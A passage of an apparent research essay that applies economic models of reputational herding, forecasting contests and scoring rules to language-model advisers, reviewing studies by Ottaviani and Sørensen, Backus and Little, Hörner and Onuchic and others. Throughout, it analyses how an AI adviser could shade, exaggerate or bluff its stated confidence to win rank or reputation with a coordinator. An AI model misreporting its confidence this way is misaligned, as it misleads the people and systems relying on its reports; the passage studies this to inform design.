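The reason is easiest to see when the prior is balanced around zero. Because of the pull towards the middle, two messages can coexist only if one stands for negative signals on average and the other for positive ones. A third message between them would have to stand for positive signals on average to coexist with the lower message and negative signals on average to coexist with the higher one, which is impossible.

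With two equally likely states and an average ability of 0.5, the adviser's private belief in the high state can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. In equilibrium, the adviser can say only "more likely" or "less likely", and the listener puts the probability of the high state at 62.5% or 37.5%. An adviser who believes 70% sends the same message as one who believes 55%. The listener isn't misled on average, so its conclusions are calibrated, but they lose discrimination because it can no longer tell strong evidence from weak.

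With average ability at 0.5, an equilibrium with even this much communication exists only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. If the prior is below one third or above two thirds, no expert can communicate anything, however good its reputation. In the two-signal model, the range at average ability 0.5 would be 25% to 75%.

Some of the remaining errors point away from the expected answer. In one equilibrium with a prior of 50.5%, an adviser who privately believes the high state is 58% likely sends the less favorable message, and the listener concludes that the high state is 42% likely. So some reports can look contrarian even in a theory of herding.

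The limit of two messages depends on how Ottaviani and Sørensen model signals. They get three messages in one case by making extreme signals more common among uninformed experts, which makes a moderate report more attractive. We should therefore not expect language models to use exactly two confidence levels. The loss of fine gradations is a more general prediction, because it follows from the result that experts do not report honestly over any range of signals.

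A listener who doesn't anticipate shading will be misled as well as underinformed. Ottaviani and Sørensen think incentives to deviate from honesty may explain behavior when the listener is not fully rational, and they cite experiments on games with biased advisers where these incentives affected outcomes even among experienced players. A coordinator that treats every stated confidence as sincere is this kind of listener, so one would expect a bias towards its prior as well as a loss of detail.

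When advisers speak in turn, the problem gets worse because each message changes the prior for the next adviser. In the two-signal model with 80% accuracy and a prior of 50%, if the first two advisers honestly report "high", the probability of the high state rises to 94%. A third adviser with a low signal still considers the high state 80% likely and hides its signal, as does every later adviser with a low signal. When the first two reports agree, both are wrong about 6% of the time, and a hundred more advisers would not correct the mistake. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that learning also stops too early with continuous signals, even though the advisers' information is independent.

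### Experts who know their own ability

All this changes if the expert knows its own ability. Suppose the prior is again 0.85, and half the experts have ability 0.9 and half 0.3. An abler expert's signal is right 95% of the time, so after a low signal it believes the low state is more likely. A weaker expert's signal is right only 65% of the time, so even after a low signal it considers the high state more likely. If the listener expects each expert to name the state it considers more likely, only able experts will say "low". Saying "low" then proves ability whichever state occurs, so weaker experts want to say it too.

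In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, able experts report their low signals, while weaker ones choose at random whether to report theirs. With these numbers, a weaker expert with a low signal reports it about 37% of the time, bluffing against its own belief. The rest of the time, it gives the expected answer and conceals its signal.

The direction of the distortion also depends on whether the listener treats a report as a signal or as a belief. A signal is raw evidence, and an extreme one suggests that the evidence is noisy. A belief already accounts for the quality of the evidence, so an extreme one suggests that the evidence is good. If the listener expects honest signals, experts who know their ability still shade their reports towards the expected answer, although in one of the models more able experts do so less. If the listener expects honest beliefs, experts have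 an incentive to exaggerate.

That second case matters most here because a confidence report is a stated belief. With two equally likely states and the signals from *Professional advice*, an expert of ability *t* can never honestly be more than (1 + *t*)/2 confident. An honest report of 90% therefore requires an ability of at least 0.8, and an honest report of 100% requires perfect ability. If experts report honestly, the listener can judge ability only by how bold the report is. Checking the outcome adds nothing, because claims made at 70% confidence come true 70% of the time whether the expert is able or weak.

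Exaggeration works only on a listener who assumes advisers are honest and does not yet have a record long enough to expose it, so the risk is greatest in early rounds.

Once the listener expects exaggeration, they discount bold reports, and the biases can't all run in one direction. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, abler experts more often sound too cautious, because they send the same message as weaker experts whose beliefs are less extreme. We therefore shouldn't expect every adviser in a population to overclaim. Some information always gets through in these examples, however lopsided the prior, because the ablest experts are willing to contradict it.

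It is unclear which version describes a language model. A model with its own past results in context has evidence of its ability on similar tasks, while one that answers each question without them may not. If the theory is right, giving advisers their own track records could change the direction of their distortion as well as its size.

### How the incentive changes over time

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, reach a similar conclusion for a manager who adjusts an investment over several periods and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, because large changes suggest that she has learned a lot. Later she becomes too reluctant to change course when new information arrives, because a large revision would suggest that her earlier decisions were poor. The evaluator in this model doesn't see the true state,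 so the result best fits listeners who rarely check outcomes. An adviser under similar incentives might start out too confident and then defend its first answer for too long.

The closest model for advisers who state probabilities is in *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias* (Valsecchi, 2023). An expert forecasts one of two equally likely outcomes in each of two periods. The expert trusts its own forecasts, but the listener suspects they are overconfident and discounts them. After the first period, the listener sees the outcome and revises the discount.

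In the last period, the expert has no future reputation to protect and wants the listener to share its view. Suppose the listener gives equal weight to the expert's forecast and to 50%. If the expert believes 70% and reports it honestly, the listener will move only to 60%, so the expert would have to say 90% to bring the listener to 70%. The listener expects this inflation, so in equilibrium the expert can again convey only a range that contains its belief.

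When the expert cares only about its reputation in the first period, its reports become more cautious. A forecast on the wrong side of 50% harms its reputation more than one on the right side helps. Valsecchi gives a numerical example with four messages in each case:

| What the expert cares about | Forecasts that share a message with 70% | Average forecast in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the current decision | 57% to 100% | 79% |
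| Reputation | 50% to 70.4% | 60% |

The same private belief therefore leads to a bold forecast in one case and a hesitant one in the other. But in the reputational case, if the listener naively expects honesty, experts who are fairly unsure move closer to 50%, while those with extreme forecasts may exaggerate them.

When the expert cares about both, its concern for reputation offsets part of the exaggeration. If more than two messages are in use, both sides then expect to do better in the first period than they would in a single encounter. This supports the designers' hope that tracking discourages false confidence, but only if the adviser already has a reason to exaggerate, such as wanting to influence the decision. If the adviser had no such reason, tracking would introduce a distortion.

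### Why experts don't say "I don't know"

In the models so far, every expert has some evidence. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, consider experts who may have none. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. Experts care mainly about looking competent.

One might expect checks on the answers to deter guessing, but in this model they don't. Suppose 60% of experts are competent and 30% of questions are answerable. If all uninformed experts admit ignorance, the listener will put the probability that such an expert is competent at

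0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.51.

If an expert guesses between two equally likely answers instead of admitting it doesn't know, it will be right half the time, and the listener will then be certain it is competent. When it is wrong, the listener learns only that it was uninformed, which it would have admitted anyway. Its expected reputation from guessing is at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.76, so it guesses. A competent expert with an unanswerable question is in the same position, because it can't guess any better than an incompetent one.

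The argument depends on the claim that a wrong guess looks no worse than an admission of ignorance. Backus and Little justify this claim by requiring that experts with identical incentives behave identically and that listeners draw their conclusions accordingly. Without this requirement, a listener could decide that wrong guesses come from incompetent experts, which could deter guessing. Backus and Little say that their central conclusions hold without it, but less cleanly. Real listeners may well judge wrong guesses more harshly than the model's listeners do. Still, the incentive to guess is easy to recognize in any adviser whose listener treats "I don't know" as a failure.

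Competent experts are better at knowing which questions have answers, and a listener can use this advantage by checking the question's difficulty. An expert who claims to know the answer to an unanswerable question then loses its reputation, even if the claim happens to be true. In the example, the question is unanswerable with probability 0.7. An incompetent expert who admits ignorance keeps a reputation of 0.6 if the question proves unanswerable and drops to zero otherwise, for an expected reputation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If it guesses, its reputation is 1 if the question proves answerable and zero otherwise, for an expected 0.30, so it does better to admit ignorance.

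More generally, if *p*ₑ is the share of answerable questions and *p*g the share of competent experts, all uninformed experts can be honest when

*p*ₑ ≤ *p*g / (1 + *p*g),

provided that experts also care at least slightly about the quality of the decision. With 60% competent experts, the limit is 37.5%. If half the questions are answerable, incompetent experts admit ignorance only half the time, and above 62.5% they never do. Competent experts still admit it whenever a question has no answer. Easier questions can therefore lead to worse decisions, because they encourage bluffing, and listeners then have to discount good advice too.

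Backus and Little suggest using peer review or consulting several experts to find out whether a question was answerable. The condition is hard to meet for AI advisers on routine work, where most tasks have an answer. It also does not directly cover an adviser who is 70% confident, because experts in the main model either know the answer or know nothing. In the Confidence Game, an agent who admits to low confidence can gain a reputation for honesty, but in Backus and Little's model the only reputation at stake is for competence.

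### A listener who must choose between two speakers

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) are more optimistic about honesty. They argue that a listener who has to choose a speaker can sustain honesty where one who only forms an opinion cannot. Their main application is training chatbots with human raters who compare two answers, one from a chatbot with access to the information it needs and one from a chatbot that can only produce something plausible.

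In the basic model, the truth is a point between −1 and 1, with every point equally likely. An expert knows the point exactly, and a "quack" knows nothing. Both make a claim at the same time, and each wants to be the one the judge selects. The judge has rough information, which rules out points more than a certain distance away. If only one claim fits this information, she has found the expert. If both fit, they are equally credible.

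Suppose the judge tosses a coin when she is indifferent between the two speakers. The quack then does best with a moderate claim, because points near the center are more likely to fit whatever she knows, so it is again pulled towards the expected. But since she is indifferent, she can instead favor the more extreme claim without being worse off. If she does this to the right degree, the quack gains nothing from moderation and is willing to spread its claims evenly over the whole range.

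The expert faces an opponent whose claims are spread just as evenly, but the expert knows the truth. A true claim always fits the judge's information, while a false one might not, so lying can only lower the expert's chance of being selected, and it tells the truth. If the judge can rule out points more than two thirds away from her own reading, one suitable rule is to select the more extreme speaker with a probability that rises from 0.5 near the center to 0.78 at the ends. Under this rule, she picks the expert 74% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she could not do better even if she committed to a rule in advance or arranged a more elaborate debate.

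Several of the assumptions can be relaxed without changing the results much. One speaker may start with a better reputation, as usually happens when a listener tracks reputations. If the judge has the same information as before but gives one speaker a 60% chance of being the expert, the expert remains honest whichever speaker it is. If the favored speaker is the quack, it avoids the outer third of the range on either side. The judge's information can also have smooth errors instead of sharp limits, although the quack then favors moderate claims. With a single speaker and a fixed alternative, an honest equilibrium still exists, but the quack sometimes makes extreme claims too often. Hörner and Onuchic leave the case of more than two speakers open.

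The judge's own information is harder to do without. If she knew nothing, the quack could imitate the expert's range of claims perfectly, and she could only choose between them at random. A coordinator therefore needs at least a partial check, such as a few tests that a correct program must pass.

The proof also requires the speakers' knowledge to be nested, meaning that the less informed speaker knows only a blurred version of what the expert knows. The proof does not hold if each speaker has independent evidence. That is probably the usual case when a coordinator consults different language models, each of which knows things the others don't, though Hörner and Onuchic do not show that honesty fails there.

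Honesty also depends on how the judge rewards advisers. The reward for Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert is its reputation, so the judge must reward two equally credible speakers equally and can't favor the bolder one. A coordinator can favor the bolder one when it picks one adviser per task, but not when it sets each adviser's future weight equal to its estimated ability, and advisers are then drawn towards the expected answer again. Many tracking systems do both, and the model doesn't cover an adviser who wants to be selected now and also to build a record for later tasks.

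Even where the judge is free to choose, she has to choose in the right way. The game has many other equilibria, including one in which nobody says anything informative, and a rater who prefers familiar answers would reward the quack's moderation. An "extreme" claim is one that the judge would have considered less likely to fit her information, regardless of the speaker's stated confidence. A coordinator that broke ties in favor of the adviser with the higher stated confidence would be using a different rule. That rule would give an adviser who is 70% sure a reason to say 90%, and Hörner and Onuchic's proof identifies no incentive against doing so.

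## Predicting the distortion when advisers compete for rank

A coordinator may grade its advisers with a proper scoring rule but give the next job only to the one with the best score. Suppose two advisers believe a claim is 70% likely to be true, and one of them reports 70%. If the other also reports 70%, they tie and each has an even chance of getting the job. If the other reports 71% instead, it wins whenever the claim is true, which it expects 70% of the time. The extra percentage point worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Any report above 70% wins equally often, because the job goes to the adviser with the better score, regardless of the margin.

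The honest adviser can reason the same way and report 72%. If both care only about the prize, the only equilibrium is for both to claim certainty, since an adviser that reported less would win only when the claim was false. Each then wins half the time, as if both had been honest. But their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, and the listener no longer learns that they had doubts.

The advisers don't need to agree for this to happen. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival who reports 90%. If she is honest, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90%, she wins when it does happen, so by her estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%. Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule would not solve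 the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice, so their redesigned contests use lotteries.

### Caring about both score and rank

Few advisers care only about winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyze two forecasters who each care about both their own proper score and beating the other. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate the reported probability towards 0 or 1.

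A small example shows how much exaggeration to expect. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each adviser has its own independent evidence about it. A rival reports honestly, and its report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser's payoff is 1 − *w* times its score (one minus the Brier score), plus *w* if it beats the rival. If it reports *q*, it wins with probability *q*² when the claim is true and (1 − *q*)² when it is false. For an adviser with private belief *p* and *w* below one half, the best report is

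*q* = 0.5 + (*p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2*w*),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes beyond them. The adviser stretches the distance between its belief and 50%, and it stretches further the more it cares about rank.

If both advisers compete, each has to respond to the other's exaggeration. In equilibrium, each reports a probability *k* times as far from 50% as their actual belief, where *k*² − *k* = 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Very confident advisers instead report certainty. The adviser who believes 70% reports the following.

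| Weight on rank (*w*) | Best report against an honest rival | Report when both compete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

In this example, advisers exaggerate less when both compete for rank. A rival who exaggerates spreads its reports over a wider range, so each extra point of confidence overtakes fewer of them.

A listener who takes these reports at face value will conclude that the advisers are overconfident, even if their private beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a listener who corrects properly for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. In the example with *w* = 0.2, the listener would read 77% as 70%. But every adviser who is more than about 78% confident reports 100%, so the listener can only read 100% as the average belief of those advisers, about 89%. The correction therefore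 restores calibration but not all the lost discrimination. The listener also needs to know how much each adviser cares about rank, or have enough past outcomes to work it out.

### Why contests and reputations push in opposite directions

Reputational herding pulls reports towards what the listener already expects. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a theory of this effect with a theory of contests, using the same assumptions about what forecasters know. In the contest, many forecasters estimate a quantity and the closest wins, splitting the prize if there is a tie.

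The expert in the earlier example has a prior centered on 50 and a signal of 80, both equally precise. The three motives lead this expert to different forecasts.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on the signal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 65 |
| To look well informed to a listener who expects honesty | 0.25 | 57.5 |
| To win a contest against others who also want to win | 0.62 | 68.5 |

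Rivals also take the prior into account, so their forecasts cluster around 50 and the contest forecaster moves away from them. The chance of being exactly right peaks at the honest forecast of 65, so a small move from there hardly changes it. But moving further from 50 reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. If all the others were honest, the best forecast would be 80, the raw signal with the prior ignored. The exaggeration in equilibrium is again milder, because there is less to gain from moving further once rivals have spread out too.

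With yes-or-no claims, an adviser trying to avoid the crowd can even report the opposite of what it believes. Suppose ten advisers all believe a claim is 70% likely and care only about having the best score. If all ten report 100%, each wins a tenth of the time. An adviser who switched to 0% would win alone whenever the claim was false, or 30% of the time. In equilibrium, seven advisers report 100% and three report 0%, and each again wins a tenth of the time. The average report is still 70%, but no single report is close to what its adviser believes. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier work with a similar result for large contests, in which forecasters with the same information spread out their forecasts to match the common prior.

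The two theories differ in how the evaluator behaves. In the reputation theory, the evaluator tries to infer what the forecaster knew, while in the contest theory, the evaluator commits to a rule in advance and looks only at the ranking. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that the public may rely on rankings because it is easier to remember who came first than how accurate everyone was. A coordinator that uses a leaderboard relies on rankings in much the same way.

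Contests and reputational incentives also differ in how much information a listener can recover. In the contest over a continuous quantity, each signal leads to a different forecast, so a listener who knows the strategy can undo the exaggeration completely. Under reputational incentives, even a listener who understands them gets only a coarse message. A contest may therefore make forecasts look worse while destroying less information. This advantage shrinks when the reports are probabilities, because they can't go beyond 0 and 1 and many different beliefs end up at the same extreme.

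The theories also predict different errors for forecasts above the prior. These turn out too high on average in a contest and too low when shaded for reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen judged that the studies of financial analysts available to them fit the contest pattern better. But exaggeration alone does not prove that a contest caused it, since experts who know their own ability may also exaggerate to build a reputation.

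Many advisers will care about both their reputation and winning the contest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines these motives in one payoff and finds that forecasts are too cautious when reputation matters more and exaggerated when the contest does. Forecasts are honest only when the two motives exactly offset each other. In the model, the balance required depends on the precision of the prior and of the signals, so one fixed mix of incentives would not keep an adviser honest across different kinds of tasks.

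### Leaders hedge and weaker advisers gamble

An adviser's standing also affects what it should report. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with others who know nothing and believe every outcome has a 50% chance. With one question whose true chance is 70% and one uninformed rival, the informed forecaster would have a 70% chance of winning if both reported honestly. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster claims certainty and the rival claims certainty about a randomly chosen outcome, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 40%.

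With many questions, the informed forecaster has the opposite incentive, to understate its confidence. Suppose it knows which answer to each of 100 questions has a 70% chance of being right, and its rivals always say 50%. If it reports 70% each time, it wins if at least 61 of those answers are right, which happens about 97.9% of the time. If it reports 60%, it needs only 56, so its chance of winning rises to 99.9%, though its expected score falls. Monroe and colleagues prove that in contests like this, no equilibrium is even approximately honest, however many questions there are.

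This disproves the common belief that a long enough contest makes everyone honest, but we learn little from the proof about how strong the incentive to misreport is. In the example, misstating every answer by ten points raises the leader's chance of winning by only about two percentage points. With a thousand questions, the leader would be almost certain to win either way, and a small reward for its actual score would probably keep it honest.

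The rule that multiplies weights by stated probabilities produces a similar pattern, in which advisers with little weight exaggerate and dominant ones hedge. But when there were very many questions, Monroe and colleagues found no exaggerating strategy that helped the weaker forecaster, and they conjecture that none does. Exaggeration therefore seems to be mainly a problem in short contests.

### What real and simulated tournaments show

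Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project competed on leaderboards and were still close to calibrated. The project was a research group in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's forecasters made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

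Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts and stayed for the year received $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy. But leaderboards ranked forecasters by Brier score, and the top 2% earned the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. If these rewards led many forecasters to exaggerate heavily, they should have been more overconfident on average than they were.

The most confident forecasts look more suspicious. Forecasters claimed certainty 7.8% of the time and were right in only 84% of those cases, compared with 90% when they claimed to be 95% sure. Extreme forecasts did especially badly early in the period when a question was open, and Moore and colleagues compare them to high-risk bets. An adviser gambling for rank would make such forecasts, but so would one that was honestly overconfident. An hour of training in probability cut overconfidence among people working alone from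 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The training did not change what they stood to gain, so much of the original overconfidence was probably honest error. The experiment compared training and teamwork, but every group had leaderboards, so it could not isolate the effect of rank.

Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, provides clearer evidence of deliberate strategy. Andrew Landgraf, who won its 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, said in an interview that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. His forecasts came from a statistical model, so this was a machine entrant whose builder had deliberately fitted its probabilities to the prize. A language model's forecasts could end up fitted to a tournament prize in the same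 way if its operator tried several versions and kept whichever placed highest. Detecting this would require the same model's forecasts on the same questions without the prize, because its final rank would not be enough to show it.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) estimated how much such strategies can gain. They simulated five-question tournaments in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 others under the scoring rule of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. With honest forecasts, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much above the 9.7% expected from pure luck. Distorting one forecast in the best way raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments, so the difference between distorting one forecast and two could be chance. With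 about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

They also found a fault in the scoring of Good Judgment Open and related platforms that encourages exaggeration even without competition. The platforms average a forecaster's score over the life of a question, which ends early if the event happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those weeks. A coordinator could make the same mistake if its advisers' successes showed up quickly and their failures took months to discover. Anyone looking for the effects of rank should rule out this timing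 problem first.

Competition can also make forecasters less willing to share what they know. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing insights helps rivals. In a multi-agent system, advisers rewarded for rank may therefore give worse explanations as well as misleading numbers.

Ranking can reward exaggeration that nobody intended. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount in a random direction, from almost nothing for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

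The reason is easiest to see if every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then always has a total squared error of 25. A forecaster who randomly says 40% or 60% has a worse expected total of 26, but with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Among hundreds of such contestants, a few will finish well ahead by luck. When Aldous made even the best contestants noticeably inaccurate, the winners were more often near the top in accuracy, but still less often than one might expect.

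None of these contestants was trying to win by misreporting. A developer who tests hundreds of agents and keeps the one with the best total may therefore select noisy, overly bold reports even if no agent has learned to exaggerate. The simulation probably overstates the problem for agents built on similar models, because it assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Aldous notes that real contestants who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so their scores differ less by chance.

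### When ordinary contests are approximately honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that a contest between two forecasters can be nearly honest without any redesign. If the contest is close and hard to predict, a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with its score on any one question. Trying to win is then almost the same as maximizing expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. Forecasters who are far ahead or far behind gain by hedging or gambling, because their chance of winning no longer rises in a straight line with their score.

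The proof assumes independent questions and enough uncertainty about the outcomes and the rival's reports. Whatever the adviser reports, the difference between the two total scores must have a standard deviation of at least 4, and the difference on each question must vary smoothly. Both advisers must also think the contest is competitive, meaning roughly that each puts its chance of winning between 20% and 80%. The limit on how far any single report can differ from the adviser's belief then shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many questions.

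Many multi-agent training runs would not meet these conditions. If a run rewards whichever adviser scores best on each prompt, every contest has one question, and the adviser who is 70% confident again claims certainty. Awarding the prize over a long series of tasks would help. If the difference in score on each task has a standard deviation of 0.2, the series needs about 400 tasks to reach the required uncertainty.

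By then, however, even a modest difference in skill may have decided the contest. Over 400 tasks, an average advantage of more than about 0.008 in Brier score would give the better adviser over an 80% chance of winning. That is roughly the advantage of a perfectly informed adviser over one whose probabilities are typically off by nine percentage points. The series must be long enough for luck to obscure the effect of any one report, but short enough that both advisers can still win. A running leaderboard makes this balance harder to strike, because the advisers can see who is ahead.

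Training copies of one model against each other would keep the contest close, but each copy might be able to predict the other's reports too well. Suppose two copies hold the same beliefs, and one reports honestly on every task. The other could give the same reports on all but one task, exaggerate slightly on that one, and win whenever the claim there was true. If it believed that claim was 70% likely, it would win 70% of the time, however many tasks there were. The distortion would be tiny on average, so a listener would hardly notice it, and random variation in the copies' answers would make this strategy less reliable.

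Adding more advisers probably makes the distortion worse. The proof covers only two, and Monroe and colleagues expect the guarantee to weaken quickly as the number grows, because each adviser then has to beat the best of all the others. Even equally good advisers would have reason to exaggerate, since an honest report that scores well on average rarely scores highest. A training run that samples many answers to each prompt and rewards only the top scorer has both this problem and the problem of the one-question contest.

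## Checking the predictions against human experts

Theories of reputation predict that experts will shade their reports towards what the listener expects, and theories of contests mostly predict the opposite. It is hard to tell from real forecasts which is right, because researchers rarely know what an expert privately believed. They can control those beliefs in a laboratory, and Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran the first experiment on the basic reputation model with a single expert.

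### The nested-balls experiment

Each ball had a colored shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. A reporter saw the shell of a ball drawn from one of two equally likely urns. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while in the uninformative urn half the shells were blue and half orange, regardless of the core. The reporter told an evaluator the shell's color. The evaluator then saw the core and stated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned 60 cents for a rating of 60%, and so was rewarded only for seeming well informed.

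The experimenters varied the prior by making either 60% or 80% of the cores blue. Reporters had to report blue shells truthfully, so they could lie only by calling an orange shell blue. Before each draw, they chose either to report honestly or to say "blue" whatever the shell's color. Each of the 94 participants kept one role for 64 periods and was randomly assigned a new partner every period.

An evaluator who trusts every report will give a rating of 67% when the report matches the core and zero when it doesn't. A reporter who sees an orange shell then faces these choices:

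| Share of blue cores | Belief that the core is orange | Expected rating for saying "orange" | Expected rating for saying "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 44% | 22% |
| 80% | 43% | 29% | 38% |

At the 60% prior, the reporter is about as sure of orange as the adviser who is 70% confident, and it gets a better rating by saying so, but only if evaluators believe that more than about 57% of reporters are honest. An evaluator who thinks all reporters always say "blue" learns nothing from hearing it and leaves the rating at 50%, which is better than the 44% for honesty. At the 80% prior, lying gets a better rating whatever evaluators believe.

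Once participants had some experience with each prior, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time at the 60% prior and 37% at the 80% prior. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. But reporters also lied when they had little to gain. Given the ratings evaluators actually gave, lying about an orange shell earned about 10 cents more than honesty at the 80% prior and about 2 cents less at the 60% prior.

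The averages combine people who behaved very differently. About 41% of the 46 reporters mostly lied under both priors, and 30% were mostly honest under both, even when honesty cost them money. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the honest group disliked lying or valued telling the truth. Only 15%, about seven people, switched between honesty and lying as the theory predicts.

### What the evaluators got wrong

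When many reporters lie, a wrong "blue" report is weaker evidence about the urn, because the reporter may have seen an orange shell from the informative urn and hidden it. Evaluators should therefore have penalized these errors less at the 80% prior, where lying was more common, but they penalized them more. The table compares their average ratings with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often reporters lied and applied Bayes' rule.

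| Report and core | Actual (60% prior) | Ideal (60% prior) | Actual (80% prior) | Ideal (80% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", core blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", core orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |

The median evaluator gave ratings as if 50% of reporters were honest at the 60% prior and 65% at the 80% prior, although honesty was less common at the 80% prior. The ratings fit a learning model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. When 80% of cores are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is right 80% of the time and so can easily seem honest.

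Evaluators' mistakes reduced the gain from lying. With ideal evaluators, an adviser who called an orange shell blue at the 80% prior would have earned about 22 cents more than an honest one, roughly double the actual gain. More sophisticated evaluators can therefore give advisers a stronger reason to lie. Meloso and colleagues suggest that making accuracy more prominent might encourage evaluators to overreact in this useful way, but it would also lead them to misjudge how much their advisers know.

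Meloso and colleagues also replaced the evaluators with computer programs. When 47 new reporters faced programs that trusted every report, the share of honest plans at the 60% prior was 17 percentage points higher, at about 66%. At the 80% prior, the share hardly changed. Trust therefore increased honesty only where it made honesty the better choice. Even at the 60% prior, reporters chose to lie about a third of the time, although honesty doubled their expected rating after an orange shell.

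Another 48 reporters faced programs that started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. Their behavior was indistinguishable from that of reporters with human evaluators. At the 60% prior, they chose the dishonest plan 46% of the time in the first 16 rounds. This gave the programs little evidence for trusting reporters more, so the incentive for honesty stayed weak. The same could happen with a coordinator that starts with no assumption about its advisers' honesty.

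The experiment tested the incentive to look well informed without the long track record that usually creates it, since each rating concerned a single ball. The results support the prediction that reports move towards the expected answer, but they don't show how far an adviser would shift a stated confidence of 70%, because reporters could name only a color.

### Young analysts and established forecasters

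Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, and from economists who forecast the whole economy. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, over bold ones (those far from the consensus). If employers judged analysts only on their errors, bold forecasts would not carry this additional risk.

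Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, were less likely to issue timely forecasts and revised more often. They may have waited for other people's forecasts to avoid standing out, but waiting may also be a sensible way for a beginner to learn.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found a similar pattern late in forecasters' careers. As forecasters grew older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. He used two decades of year-end forecasts in *Business Week*, an American magazine. The forecasts came from dozens of economists and econometric models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine.

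These results are the reverse of Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people exaggerate when young and become too cautious later. Marinovic and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that young forecasters are cautious because they know little about their own ability, while older ones have learned that they are good and want to show it. This matches the theoretical result that experts who know their ability have more reason to exaggerate.

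Age changes many things besides reputation, including job security and who is still in the profession. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (2019) better isolates the effect of reputation by comparing analysts who barely made an annual all-star ranking with those who barely missed it. The two groups should have had similar records, so later differences are more likely to come from the all-star title. The new stars became bolder, more optimistic and less accurate, yet markets reacted more strongly to their forecast revisions.

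Contest leaders in Monroe and colleagues' model hedge to protect their advantage, but the new stars did not. An all-star title may be safer than a lead on a running leaderboard, because one bad forecast won't remove it before the next annual ranking. Marinovic and colleagues cite Clarke and Subramanian (2006), who found that the boldest analysts tended to have either unusually good or unusually poor records. Those with poor records may be gambling to recover, while those with good ones may be confident or secure.

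Lamont's age pattern also depends on the survey. Tom Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested it on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark traced this to how the two surveys were conducted. One important difference is that *Business Week* published the forecasters' names with their forecasts, while the Philadelphia survey does not.

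### Evidence that forecasters exaggerate

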